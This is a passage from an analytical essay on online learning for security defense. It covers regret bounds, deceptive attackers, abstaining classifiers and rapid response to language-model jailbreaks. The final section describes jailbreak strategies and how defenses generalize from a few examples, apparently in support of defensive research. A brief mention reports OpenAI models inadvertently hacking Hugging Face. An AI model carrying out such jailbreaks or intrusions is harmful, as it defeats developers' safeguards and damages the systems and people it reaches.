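The growth rates are not all comparable, because the studies measure the learner against different alternatives. In every study, though, the defender receives some feedback. Zheng and colleagues also describe an earlier game, FlipIt, in which two players secretly take control of a resource from each other and neither receives any feedback. In that game, replacing keys at regular intervals from a random starting time is a best response to an attacker who follows the same kind of schedule. The defender sets the schedule in advance because no later feedback will help improve it.

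An attacker who copies encrypted messages and breaks the encryption on another computer leaves no trace of the decryption in the victim's logs. A defender who waited to observe such an attack might wait forever, and changing the encryption later would not protect messages that the attacker had already copied.

This problem became urgent in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them while testing unreleased AI models and reported them to the US government. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

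Defenders acted without waiting for an attack. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Three days after the NSA's advice, Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies supported a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

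Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, partly because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. This is proactive defense, and it resembles the what-if analysis that Biggio and colleagues recommend. Researchers had already shown that the weaknesses existed, so the defenders did not have to rely only on guesses about what attackers might try.

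### The cost of moving the budget

Barth and colleagues give the example of a security officer who moves budget without penalty by reassigning staff from firewall rules to database access controls. Even such a small change takes time and training, but the multiplicative-weights rule makes only small changes when the contest is long.

In the shop with two doors, the burglar alternates doors and the owner plans for 10,000 nights. Each night, the owner moves about 0.3% of the guard's hours from one door to the other, which adds up to about 29 nights' worth of guard duty. An owner who always sent the guard to the last door attacked would move all the hours every night, or 10,000 nights' worth.

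A similar calculation applies to any number of known edges, n, if every attack surface is at least 1. With β set for a contest of T rounds, the share of the budget that moves in one round is at most about

(1/4) × √(2 ln n / T)

Over T rounds, the defender therefore moves at most about √(2T ln n)/4 times the budget, which is a quarter of the leading term in Freund and Schapire's regret bound. If moving a unit of budget were as harmful as reducing the attacker's costs by one unit, the guarantee would be about 25% weaker, but average regret would still fall at the same rate. Algorithm 1 also makes larger moves when new edges are discovered, but this happens only once per edge. A penalty proportional to the amount moved therefore does not seriously weaken the 2010 result.

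A bigger problem arises if each change has a fixed cost, such as that of a committee meeting or a system outage, however little money is moved. The multiplicative-weights rule changes the allocation in almost every round, so the average cost per round never becomes negligible.

The defender can change the allocation once every m attacks, using what it learned from all of them. Over T rounds, this reduces the number of changes to T/m but increases the regret from learning to the order of √(mT). With a million rounds and m = 100, both T/m and √(mT) equal 10,000. In general, the best choice of m makes the sum of the two of the order of T^(2/3).

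Randomness can reduce the number of changes further. Balcan and colleagues point out that an algorithm called Follow the Lazy Leader keeps the same patrol schedule for about √T rounds at a time, yet its regret grows only at a rate of about √T when the defender sees each attacker's type. Keeping the schedule fixed for that long also gives attackers time to study it, which makes their behavior a more reliable guide to what they want.

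Partial information removes this advantage. Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres proved in 2014 that when every switch has a fixed cost and a learner sees only the result of the option it chose, regret must in general grow at a rate of about T^(2/3). Without the switching cost, or with full information, a rate of √T is possible. The learner cannot find out how another option is doing without switching to it, so it incurs the switching cost when gathering information as well as when moving to a better option.

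Some defenses can hardly be changed once they are in place. In DiMolfetta's report, the NSA also warned that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. A buyer who waits for an attack would then have to replace the equipment. Sunk costs of this kind made early investment more attractive in Böhme and Moore's model.

Defenders can, however, spend money in advance to make later changes cheaper. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the December announcements made agility, more than faith in any single algorithm, the measure of readiness. An organization that can easily replace its encryption algorithms has a more liquid budget, in Barth and colleagues' sense, and can react quickly when new weaknesses are found.

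### Answering before the next attack

In the 2010 model, the defender always finishes analyzing one attack before the next begins, but real attackers do not wait. Suppose five attacks take place in the time the defender needs to analyze and answer one. In the example of the firm with two entrances, the attacker can then use each entrance five times before meeting resistance, and the firm loses 1,000 instead of 200.

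The defender can still learn from delayed information. One clumsy but effective method is to rotate through several copies of the learning rule. If k attacks occur during each response, the defender keeps k copies and uses each one for every k-th attack. By the time a copy is used again, the defender has analyzed the last attack that copy handled. Each copy handles T/k attacks, so its regret is on the order of √(T/k), and the total regret for all k copies is on the order of √(kT).

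This defender needs k times as many attacks to reach the same average regret as a defender without delays. If ten attacks occur during each response, guaranteeing an ROA ratio of 1.1 on two parallel edges takes about 7,500 attacks instead of 750.

In both cases, the defender has time for about 750 complete responses. A defender under constant attack who needs only an hour per response would reach the guarantee in about a month. Barth and colleagues therefore advise organizations to build testing labs that let them release patches quickly once they see attackers exploiting a vulnerability.

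More frequent attacks increase the total damage during the wait, and they shorten the wait only if the defender also responds faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the signatories of a letter on AI and cybersecurity expected AI models to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months.

Delay matters in the low-stakes setting too. In *low vs high stakes alignment*, awestover later restated Christiano's idea with a retraining delay of roughly one to three months. If an AI system makes a million decisions a day, a two-month delay covers about k = 60 million decisions. With a total shortfall of ρk√T, the average shortfall per decision would take about a billion years to fall to 0.1ρ, ignoring constants. With a total of ρ√(kT), which the method of taking turns achieves for convex problems, it would take about 16 years. That is still a long time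 to tolerate mistakes, so a low-stakes system needs fast retraining as well as small losses from each decision.

Speed can also help during an attack, a benefit the 2010 model leaves out. In the model, an attack is a single move, and the defender can respond only when it is over. A real intruder may need hours or days to get from a web server to a database, and a defender who notices the first step may be able to stop the rest. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI later said that it could have prevented the hack by reacting sooner.

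## Is the best fixed defense the right standard, and can attackers mislead the learner?

Barth and colleagues promise that a reactive defender who survives and observes attacks will do nearly as well as the best fixed defense would have done against the same attacks. But a different defense might have led to different attacks, and real proactive defenders change their plans over time. An attacker who knows how the defender learns may also be able to exploit the learning process.

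### Harm and deterrence

The theorems compare only the costs that two defenses impose on the same attacks, so two defenders can score almost equally while suffering very different harm.

Suppose a firm has a budget of 1 to defend two edges, each with an attack surface of 1. One leads to its public website and the other to its customer records. An attacker earns 1 from either, but the firm loses 1 from an attack on the website and 100 from an attack on the records. If a proactive defender puts 0.49 on the website and 0.51 on the records, a profit-seeking attacker always chooses the website, and the firm loses 1 per attack. Against Algorithm 1, the same attacker alternates between the two edges, so the firm loses an average of 50.5 per attack. The attacker's average profit is close to 0.5 in both cases, so the two defenses are about equally good by the standard of Theorem 1.

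The firm could correct much of this by counting each attack on the records as a hundred attacks. With β close to 1, attackers would then use the website about a hundred times as often as they attack the records, and the average harm would fall to about 2. But Algorithm 1 does not use the defender's losses.

The comparison also does not account for attacks that a fixed defense would have deterred. In the example of the firm with two entrances, suppose the budget is now 2.1 and each attack has a payoff of 1. An even split makes every attack cost 1.05, more than its payoff. An attacker who considers only the next attack would still make one free attack on each edge against Algorithm 1 before stopping.

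A more patient attacker can make a third attack at a loss of 0.05. This decoy draws budget away from the other edge, where a fourth attack costs only 0.81, so the pair earns a profit of about 0.14. Each repetition of the pair earns less, because β rises toward 1 as the record grows, and repeating it stops being profitable after 30 attacks in all. The theorem compares the attacker's total profit with what the same 30 attacks would have earned against the even split. The difference is only about 4.1, even though the even split would have prevented all 30 attacks.

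Algorithm 1 eventually deters such attackers. Suppose every attack would lose at least μ against some fixed defense. Then N attacks against Algorithm 1 earn at most the total regret minus μN. The regret grows in proportion to √N, so this bound eventually becomes negative. A profit-seeking attacker must stop before then, which limits the number of attacks to roughly 2 ln n × (B/μ)². In the example, the full calculation with Freund and Schapire's constant gives a limit of about 2,600, far above the 30 attacks that the decoys make profitable.

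The earlier comparison with a cautious minimax defender partly answers this objection, because it limits the attacker's average profit no matter how the attacker would have responded to another defense. It does not limit the number of attacks or the harm they do, and it does not cover a fixed defense that protects the defender better than the minimax defense by steering attackers toward less harmful targets.

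### Policy regret

*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2011) shows how minimizing ordinary regret can lead a defender to abandon deterrence. In the paper's example, a police chief chooses each day between heavy and light inspection, and drivers choose whether to speed.

| | Drivers speed | Drivers obey the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy inspection | Chief 0.19, driver 0 | Chief 0.7, driver 0.8 |
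| Light inspection | Chief 0.2, driver 1 | Chief 1, driver 0.8 |

Light inspection is better for the chief whatever drivers do on a given day, so a chief who minimizes ordinary regret ends up inspecting lightly. Drivers then speed, and the chief earns 0.2 a day. The chief could instead publicly commit to heavy inspection on a random fifth of days, which would make speeding no more attractive than obeying. If drivers then obeyed, the chief would earn 0.94 a day on average.

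A firm that cuts its security budget after a quiet year would make this mistake. Algorithm 1 would not make quite the same one, because it always spends the whole budget, even when attacks stop.

A measure called policy regret takes these reactions into account:

policy regret = the learner's total loss − the total loss if the learner had used the best single option throughout and the opponent had responded to that

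Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret makes little sense against an opponent who adapts. It compares the learner with an impossible competitor, one who makes different choices while the opponent still responds to the learner's. A learner can even achieve low regret by provoking the opponent, in which case, they write, it is only "learning how to make its competitors look bad". If choosing one option always makes the opponent inflict the maximum loss on every option in the next round, a learner who keeps choosing it has almost no regret, because no alternative looks better.

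They prove that no learner can guarantee a low average policy regret against every opponent. Suppose a shop owner posts a guard at one of two doors each night, choosing at random, and a gang knows the owner's rule for choosing. If the guard starts at the door the owner was more likely to choose, the gang robs the shop every night from then on, wherever the guard stands. Otherwise, it never attacks. The owner has at least a 50% chance of being robbed every later night, but would never have been robbed by always using the other door. The average policy regret therefore never falls below about 1/2. The ordinary regret is zero, because moving the guard on any later night would have made no difference.

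Real attackers can have a similarly lasting advantage, for instance when an early intruder leaves a hidden way back into a network. Low policy regret becomes possible if the opponent responds only to the last m rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari have the learner keep each choice for a block of τ rounds and update once per block, using the average loss. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect the opponent's reaction to older choices. If R(J) is the learner's ordinary regret over J rounds, then

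policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

When R(J) is about √J, the best block length is about T^(1/3), and policy regret grows as T^(2/3). With a million rounds, blocks of 100 and an opponent who remembers one round, policy regret averages about 0.02 per round, ignoring constants. A defender using this method changes the defense less often but learns how attackers behave once they have adjusted to it.

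Limited memory is a stronger assumption than it may seem. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out that one early change can alter what the opponent sees next, and so affect its behavior long after the first m rounds. They study a broader form of policy regret, in which the alternative strategy can also respond to events, and prove that this regret still grows in proportion to T in the worst case if memory is unlimited.

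Blocki and colleagues instead consider opponents who leave and are replaced, such as tourists who spend a week in town or temporary hospital staff who might snoop in patient records. If each group of tourists obeys the speed limit after seeing one heavy inspection, the chief can inspect heavily on their first day and lightly on the other six. The chief's average is 0.96 if they obey on the first day and 0.88 if they speed that day. A learner can find such a strategy without knowing what drivers want. However, no efficient method works for all games of this kind unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

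### Proactive defenders who revise their plans

The proactive defender in the theorems never changes the allocation. To extend their results to a defender who may change it a fixed number of times, Barth and colleagues cite *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998), which compares a learner with the best sequence of options that changes at most k times.

A simple way to compete with such a sequence is to treat every possible schedule of changes as a separate option. With n original options, there are roughly (nT)^k schedules. The logarithm of that number is k ln(nT), so total regret is on the order of √(kT ln(nT)). Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) introduce the problem with this argument in *Online Learning with Shifting and Drifting Experts*, but the method would have to track an enormous number of schedules.

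The practical method keeps one weight per option. After each ordinary update, it moves a small fraction of each option's weight to the others, so an option that has done badly for years keeps enough weight to recover quickly when conditions change. If the fraction is about k/T, total regret is on the order of √(kT ln(nT/k)). The averages below, for 100 options and 10,000 rounds, ignore constant factors.

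| Changes allowed to the proactive defender | Average regret per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 |

Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz note that average regret still falls to zero if the number of changes grows more slowly than T/ln T. A reactive defender can therefore eventually match a proactive one who revises the plan occasionally, but cannot hope to match one who revises it every ten rounds, since losses cannot exceed 1 per round. The comparison still uses the same attacks for both defenders, so it leaves out the benefit of proactive revisions that would have kept attackers away.

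Algorithm 1 neither shares weight in this way nor discounts old attacks exponentially, though Barth and colleagues recommend such discounting to security officers. Either change would make it respond faster in the earlier example with β = 0.9, where attackers switch permanently to edge 2 after fifty attacks on edge 1.

| Rule | Attacks on edge 2 before it gets half the budget | Highest long-run share for an edge that attackers always use |
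|---|---|---|
| Count all attacks equally | 50 | 100% |
| Share 1% of each edge's weight after every attack | 17 | 91% |
| Discount past attacks by 5% after every new attack | 13 | 89% |

Discounting helps when attackers change their methods, because the defender notices sooner. If attackers never change, discounting wastes about a tenth of the budget indefinitely, and the defender no longer converges to the best fixed defense. The theorems therefore do not directly support the advice to discount, but the advice is sensible for an organization whose systems and attackers keep changing. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) also finds that discounting helps against an opponent who adapts. In its model, each adaptation raises the defender's losses for a limited time with discounting and indefinitely without it.

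### Attackers who know the learning rule

The decoy attacks show that an attacker can profit from knowing Algorithm 1. The guarantee already allows for this, because the defender is trying to maximize the attacker's cost, which makes the contest zero-sum in that cost.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a short proof that an attacker cannot gain much extra against a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. The learner does almost as well as someone who knew how often the attacker would use each attack and chose the best fixed response. That response would keep the attacker's gain to at most the value of the game, so the attacker can exceed that value by at most the learner's regret.

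Attackers can collect that extra gain, up to a constant factor, according to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026). Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that an attacker who makes the most profitable attack in every round falls short of the best possible plan by no more than the learner's regret. With a well-chosen β, that regret is of order √T, so the advantage of planning ahead, averaged per round, shrinks to zero as T grows.

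Most real contests are not zero-sum, because a theft can be worth more or less to the thief than to the victim. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 at A but only 1 at B. If the guard is at the attacked target, neither side gains or loses.

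A defender who knows these payoffs can commit to guarding A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects 0.75 from either target. Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks the tie by choosing A, in which case the defender loses only 0.25 on average. Guarding A very slightly less often would make the attacker strictly prefer A.

A defender who does not know the payoffs may try several schedules and infer the payoffs from the attacker's choices. But the attacker can behave as if A were also worth 1. The defender then guards both targets equally, the attacker goes to A and earns 1.5, and the defender loses 0.5. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in security games of this type can always do best this way, by misleading the defender into the maximin defense, which is the best defense against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have calculated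 that defense without observing any attacks. Gan and colleagues relate such deception to the poisoning of training data.

Multiplicative weights does not infer payoffs, but an attacker can mislead it too. Suppose the attacker attacks A in 49% of rounds and B in 51%. The learner eventually guards B almost all the time, so the attacker earns 3 from nearly every attack on A.

| Defender | Time guarding A | Attacks | Attacker's average gain | Defender's average loss |
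|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the best schedule | 75% | Always A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Infers payoffs from a deceptive attacker | 50% | Always A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiplicative weights, attacker uses decoys | Nearly 0% | 49% A, 51% B | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| Multiplicative weights, every attacker takes the best target | About 75% | Half A, half B | About 0.75 | About 0.5 |

The learner in the third row has no regret, because a guard who always stayed at B would also have lost 0.49, and one who always stayed at A would have lost 0.51. However, the learner loses about twice as much as the defender who commits. If A were worth only 1 to the attacker, the attacker would earn an average of 0.49 with the same decoys, slightly less than the 0.5 it could get without them.

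The fourth row shows that the defender can lose this much without any deception. Many independent attackers would have little reason to set up decoys that benefit others, but they still go to B whenever the guard spends more than 75% of the time at A, and return to A whenever the guard spends less. The learner keeps following them, so half the attacks fall on the less protected target.

### Who commits first

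In the two-target game, the defender does well by committing to a schedule that the attacker must take as given. A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by publicly committing first, when the other player then responds in its own best interest. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a player facing a no-regret learner can earn an average arbitrarily close to its own Stackelberg value. The attacker's Stackelberg value in this game is 1.5.

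A purely reactive defender thus lets the attacker commit first. In a zero-sum game the defender loses nothing by this, since the minimax theorem implies that each player can do equally well whoever commits first. In other games, the defender can do much worse than by committing first. This gives advocates of proactive defense an argument that does not depend on attacks being catastrophic or responses being slow.

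Some learners let the attacker earn even more. Deng and colleagues construct a game in which the attacker has two attacks and the defender has three defenses. In this version, each cell gives the attacker's payoff, then the defender's.

| | Defense L | Defense M | Defense R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Attack 2 | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker's Stackelberg value is 0, but the attacker can average 0.99 per round against a defender who always picks the defense with the best total so far. The attacker uses attack 1 for 500 rounds and attack 2 for the next 500. Defense L leads during the first half, so the attacker earns nothing. In the second half, L loses its 5-point lead over R within five rounds. M starts that half 500 points behind and needs all of it to catch up, so R leads for about 495 rounds, and the attacker earns 2 in each. Over a long enough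 contest, multiplicative weights gives a similar result, because it puts nearly all its weight on a defense that is clearly ahead.

The defender has no ordinary regret here, since no single defense would have done noticeably better over all 1,000 rounds. But it would have earned 1 more each time it used R if it had used M instead. A learner with no swap regret avoids such mistakes, because it does nearly as well as if it had replaced each option with the best substitute in the rounds where it used that option. Deng and colleagues prove that such a learner limits the attacker to the Stackelberg value. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a standard way to convert any learner with no ordinary regret into one with no swap regret.

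The conversion does not help in the two-target game, because a learner with only two options and no ordinary regret already has no swap regret. The problem in that game is the attacker's Stackelberg value of 1.5.

Finding the attacker's best plan can be very hard in games that are not zero-sum. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's against multiplicative weights and many similar rules. This difficulty offers defenders little protection, because an attacker needs hardly any computation to mix decoys and real attacks in a ratio of 51 to 49.

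Defenders can respond by making deception less profitable. In the two-target game, Gan and colleagues suggest that a defender whose evidence points to an even split should guard B only 49% of the time. An attacker who pretends that both targets are worth the same must then attack B to keep up the pretense. The attacker earns about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would earn by behaving honestly. The method assumes that the attacker never drops the pretense, and it does not count losses during the learning period.

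The patrol-scheduling method of Balcan and colleagues takes into account how attackers would have responded to other schedules, and is better suited to honest attackers like those in the fourth row of the table. It could learn to guard A about 75% of the time and let attackers prefer A. When the defender sees each attacker's type, the method's guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses who attacks next after studying all the defender's earlier schedules. But the guarantee requires each attacker to choose the target that is best for them in that round, which an attacker who uses decoys does not do.

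## Does the result carry over to classifiers and language models?

The 2010 theorems concern a defender who divides a budget among the edges of an attack graph. A developer who protects a spam filter or a chatbot instead chooses a rule that accepts some inputs and refuses others, and the same rule applies to legitimate users and attackers.

### From budgets to decision rules

Some parts of the model of Barth and colleagues have a close counterpart in a classifier, and others have none.

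| 2010 model | Classifier |
|---|---|
| The attacker sees the current division of the budget | The attacker can study the classifier, or at least try inputs on it |
| The defender learns the attacker's path after each attack | Someone must notice that an accepted input was an attack |
| The defender has a fixed budget | The developer can refuse only so many legitimate inputs before users object |
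| Every attack succeeds, at a cost | An input gets through or it doesn't, and the attacker's cost is the effort of finding one that does |
| The graph has a limited number of edges | An attack has practically unlimited variants |
| An attack on one edge reveals nothing about the others | One example can help the classifier recognize similar attacks |
| Nobody else uses the edges | Legitimate users send inputs too |

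Legitimate users make the biggest difference. A false positive is a legitimate input that the classifier refuses, and the number of false positives that users will tolerate works somewhat like a budget. Suppose users will tolerate the refusal of 1% of legitimate messages. If blocking a new attack also blocks the 0.4% of legitimate messages that resemble it, the developer can block two such attacks but not three. If an attack resembles no legitimate message, the developer can keep blocking it forever without adding false positives. The 2010 model has no equivalent, because strengthening one edge always takes budget from another.

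The regret bound still applies if the developer can list all the classifiers being considered. Each classifier becomes an option in online learning and loses 1 whenever it accepts an attack or refuses a legitimate input. With a million classifiers and a million inputs, Freund and Schapire's bound limits the regret of multiplicative weights to about 5,300 errors, or roughly one extra error per 190 inputs. The developer must find out afterwards whether each input was an attack, even if the classifier refused it.

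However, doing as well as the best option in hindsight is a weaker achievement for classifiers than for attack graphs. In an attack graph, attackers who avoid one edge must use another, and the number of edges is limited. Spammers who can no longer write "che4p" have almost endless other spellings, so a developer who learns about them one at a time may never catch up.

Generalization can make up for this. A filter that has learned from "che4p" may also catch "ch3ap" the first time a spammer uses it. How well reactive defense works for classifiers therefore depends on how much the developer can learn from each successful attack.

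### Learning from successful attacks

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) contains the closest theoretical counterpart to the 2010 result. A perturbation set contains all the altered versions of an input that an attacker could use, such as every readable misspelling of a message. Most earlier methods required the designer to specify this set in advance. Montasser and colleagues study what guarantees are possible when the set is unknown to the learner.

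In the online version of the problem, each round begins with an ordinary input drawn at random. The attacker knows the current classifier and looks for an altered version of the input that the classifier will get wrong. The learner sees only the altered version, classifies it, and then finds out the correct answer. The learner aims to limit the total number of successful attacks.

Suppose one of N known rules classifies every input correctly, including every altered version. The learner can follow the majority vote of the rules that have been right so far. Whenever an attack succeeds, at least half of those rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. The learner can therefore suffer at most log₂ N successful attacks, which means at most 19 for a million rules.

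The general bound replaces log₂ N with the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules. This is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner while at least one rule remains consistent with all the answers. It is never more than log₂ N and can be much smaller.

This guarantee sets a fixed limit on the total number of successful attacks, however long the contest lasts and whatever alterations the attacker can make. In that respect it is stronger than the guarantee of Barth and colleagues, which allows the defender's total regret to grow forever.

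Montasser and colleagues also prove that some successful attacks are unavoidable. If each rule is one of 1,025 possible cutoffs on a suspicion score, the majority method suffers at most ten successful attacks, but an attacker can force at least five on any learner, even one that knows everything about ordinary inputs. More data about legitimate users doesn't show which alterations attackers can make, so the learner has to find that out from real or simulated attacks. For other sets of rules, a large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds on the number of successful attacks.

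The upper bound depends on strong assumptions. At least one available rule must be perfectly robust, meaning no attacker can fool it, and nobody has shown that such a rule exists for a chatbot. Someone must also notice each successful attack, and the developer must be able to update the classifier. Montasser and colleagues suggest this is realistic for a classifier that runs in the cloud or receives regular updates. It is less realistic for a model that people can download and run without installing updates.

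The bound can also be too large to be useful. A classifier with 12 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has at most 2 to the power of 192 billion possible settings. If each setting counts as a separate rule, the limit is 192 billion successful attacks. The Littlestone dimension could be much lower, but taking a majority vote over so many rules would still be impossible.

Even for very simple classifiers, there may be no limit on the number of mistakes. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, point out that classifiers that compare a score with a cutoff have infinite Littlestone dimension when the cutoff can be any number between 0 and 1. If the learner knows only that the cutoff lies between 0.3 and 0.7, an opponent can submit an input that scores 0.5. Whatever the learner answers, some cutoff in that range makes the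 answer wrong. Each mistake halves the range, but the opponent can repeat this forever.

The same theory can also apply when a developer tests a classifier before releasing it. The developer runs an attack program against the classifier, updates the classifier after every successful attack, and releases a version that has survived enough attempts in a row. Montasser and colleagues prove that this version will probably resist future attacks by the same program. A different program, or one that adapts to the released classifier, may still defeat it. The developer is a proactive defender who applies a reactive learning rule to simulated attacks, as in the network-design method of Chakrabarty and colleagues.

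*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) shows how much a little advance knowledge can help, even in a harder contest where the attacker also chooses the original inputs. The learner does not know which alterations are possible, but it has a finite list of candidate perturbation sets that includes the right one. It trains one expert for each candidate, follows the majority and drops every expert that makes a mistake. When no experts remain, it brings them all back and starts again.

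If the expert with the right perturbation set makes at most L mistakes, the whole group makes at most about (L + 1) × log₂ G mistakes, where G is the number of candidates. With L = 5 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is about 60. A proactive analyst could therefore help a reactive learner by listing possible kinds of attack, without having to predict which kind will occur.

Ashkezari also studies the case where no rule is perfect, assuming the learner knows the perturbation set. Regret then grows as √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, much as in the 2010 theorem. The learner must see the original input after each round, so a chatbot's developer would have to work out the plain request behind each disguised one. Infinite lists of candidates remain an open problem.

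Other assumptions about attackers can make learning much slower. Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) prove in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* that when people differ in how they can manipulate their data, the number of mistakes may grow in proportion to the number of rules rather than its logarithm.

### The price of refusing legitimate inputs

Montasser and colleagues count errors on altered inputs and require the classifier to answer every time. In practice, a classifier can often decline to answer. A spam filter can hold a message for a person to check, and a medical program can refer a patient to a doctor. Goel and colleagues add this option, called abstention, and use it to measure the burden on legitimate users.

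In their model, ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an attacker inserts any number of other inputs among them. The learner may classify an input or abstain. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only on an ordinary input. Nobody tells the learner which inputs the attacker inserted.

The cutoff example shows why this helps. A learner who knows that the cutoff lies between 0.3 and 0.7 can abstain on everything in that range. An attacker who keeps submitting inputs there gains nothing, because the learner isn't penalized for abstaining on them. If the learner finds out the correct answers afterwards, it can use ordinary inputs in the range to gradually narrow it, so it abstains on fewer and fewer legitimate users.

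Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, work out the best possible balance between the two kinds of error. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination. For cutoffs, d is 1, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

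If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then

wrong answers ≤ d × ln(1 + b) / ln(4/3)

expected wrongful abstentions ≤ 2T / b

where the learner chooses b. A larger b means fewer abstentions but more wrong answers. The learner estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each possible answer. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, so that if the answer turns out to be wrong, the learner has at least eliminated many rules.

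If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the bounds are much higher. It can keep wrong answers to the order of T^a and wrongful abstentions to the order of d × T^(1−a), for any a it chooses with 0 ≤ a < 1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do better in general, apart from constant factors. The bounds below are for a million inputs and d = 1, and those for an unknown distribution ignore constant factors.

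| What the learner knows about ordinary inputs | Wrong answers | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution, with b = 1,000 | 24 | 2,000 |
| The distribution, with b = 1,000,000 | 48 | 2 |
| Nothing, with a = 1/4 | 32 | 32,000 |
| Nothing, with a = 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nothing, with a = 3/4 | 32,000 | 32 |

Knowing the legitimate users is therefore extremely valuable in this model. A developer can learn about them before any attack occurs, without guessing what attackers will do. The guarantee for a known distribution also holds when attackers adapt to the learner. A company that already runs a popular service has plenty of data on ordinary requests, although these can change as people find new uses for the service.

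The bounds for an unknown distribution assume that the attacker chooses all the inserted inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues prove similar results for some classifiers when attackers adapt, but with much larger factors. For classifiers that add up weighted features, like the spam filters Biggio and colleagues tested, the bounds include the fifth power of the number of features. With only ten features, that factor is 100,000, and a logarithmic factor makes the bound larger still.

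One extension matters especially for chatbots, because a developer may never find out whether a refused request was legitimate. Blanchard and colleagues show that the learner can achieve essentially the same balance against attackers who plan in advance, even if it never learns the right answer after abstaining.

### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

Experiments with language models test generalization directly, without assuming a perfect rule exists. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its developer has trained it to refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have publicly broken even some of the best defenses within hours of release. It proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and adapt quickly, instead of trying to build a model that resists every attack.

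The benchmark includes six known jailbreak strategies, ranging from automated rewording to long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. The defender sees a few successful examples of each strategy and updates the defense. The benchmark then measures how often new attacks succeed, using both the same strategies and altered versions the defender has not seen. It also uses WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to measure how many harmless requests the updated system refuses.

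All five defenses in the study depend on what Peng and colleagues call proliferation, in which a language model is given an observed jailbreak and writes similar ones aimed at other kinds of harmful material. The researchers generated 1,000 such attempts for each strategy, and the defenses used them in different ways.

| Defense | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier that screens requests | Largest reduction in successful attacks, on both known strategies and altered versions |
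| Regex | Blocks requests that match certain text patterns | Strong on known strategies, much weaker on altered versions |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of requests | Also much weaker on altered versions |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the screening classifier the five most similar known attacks | Loses less on altered versions than the two methods above |
| Defense prompt | Adds text to each request to neutralize attacks | Sometimes works better on altered versions, but gains little from extra examples |

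After one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of attacks more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on altered versions, averaged over three language models. Much of the improvement came from the extra examples. With one observed example per strategy and no proliferation, about 12% of all test attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers used all 1,000 attempts. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, but less consistently.

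In the 2010 model, the defender has to suffer an attack on each edge. Here, one example was enough to block most attacks of the same kind. Generalization may therefore make reactive defense much faster for language models than the 2010 theorems imply.

Still, a 15-fold reduction does not stop a persistent attacker. If one attempt in three used to succeed, one in 45 still does, so the attacker needs about 45 attempts on average instead of three. A program can make 45 attempts quickly. In this respect rapid response resembles spending on an edge, which raises the attacker's cost but does not block the attack. The extra attempts may also give the developer more chances to notice the attack.

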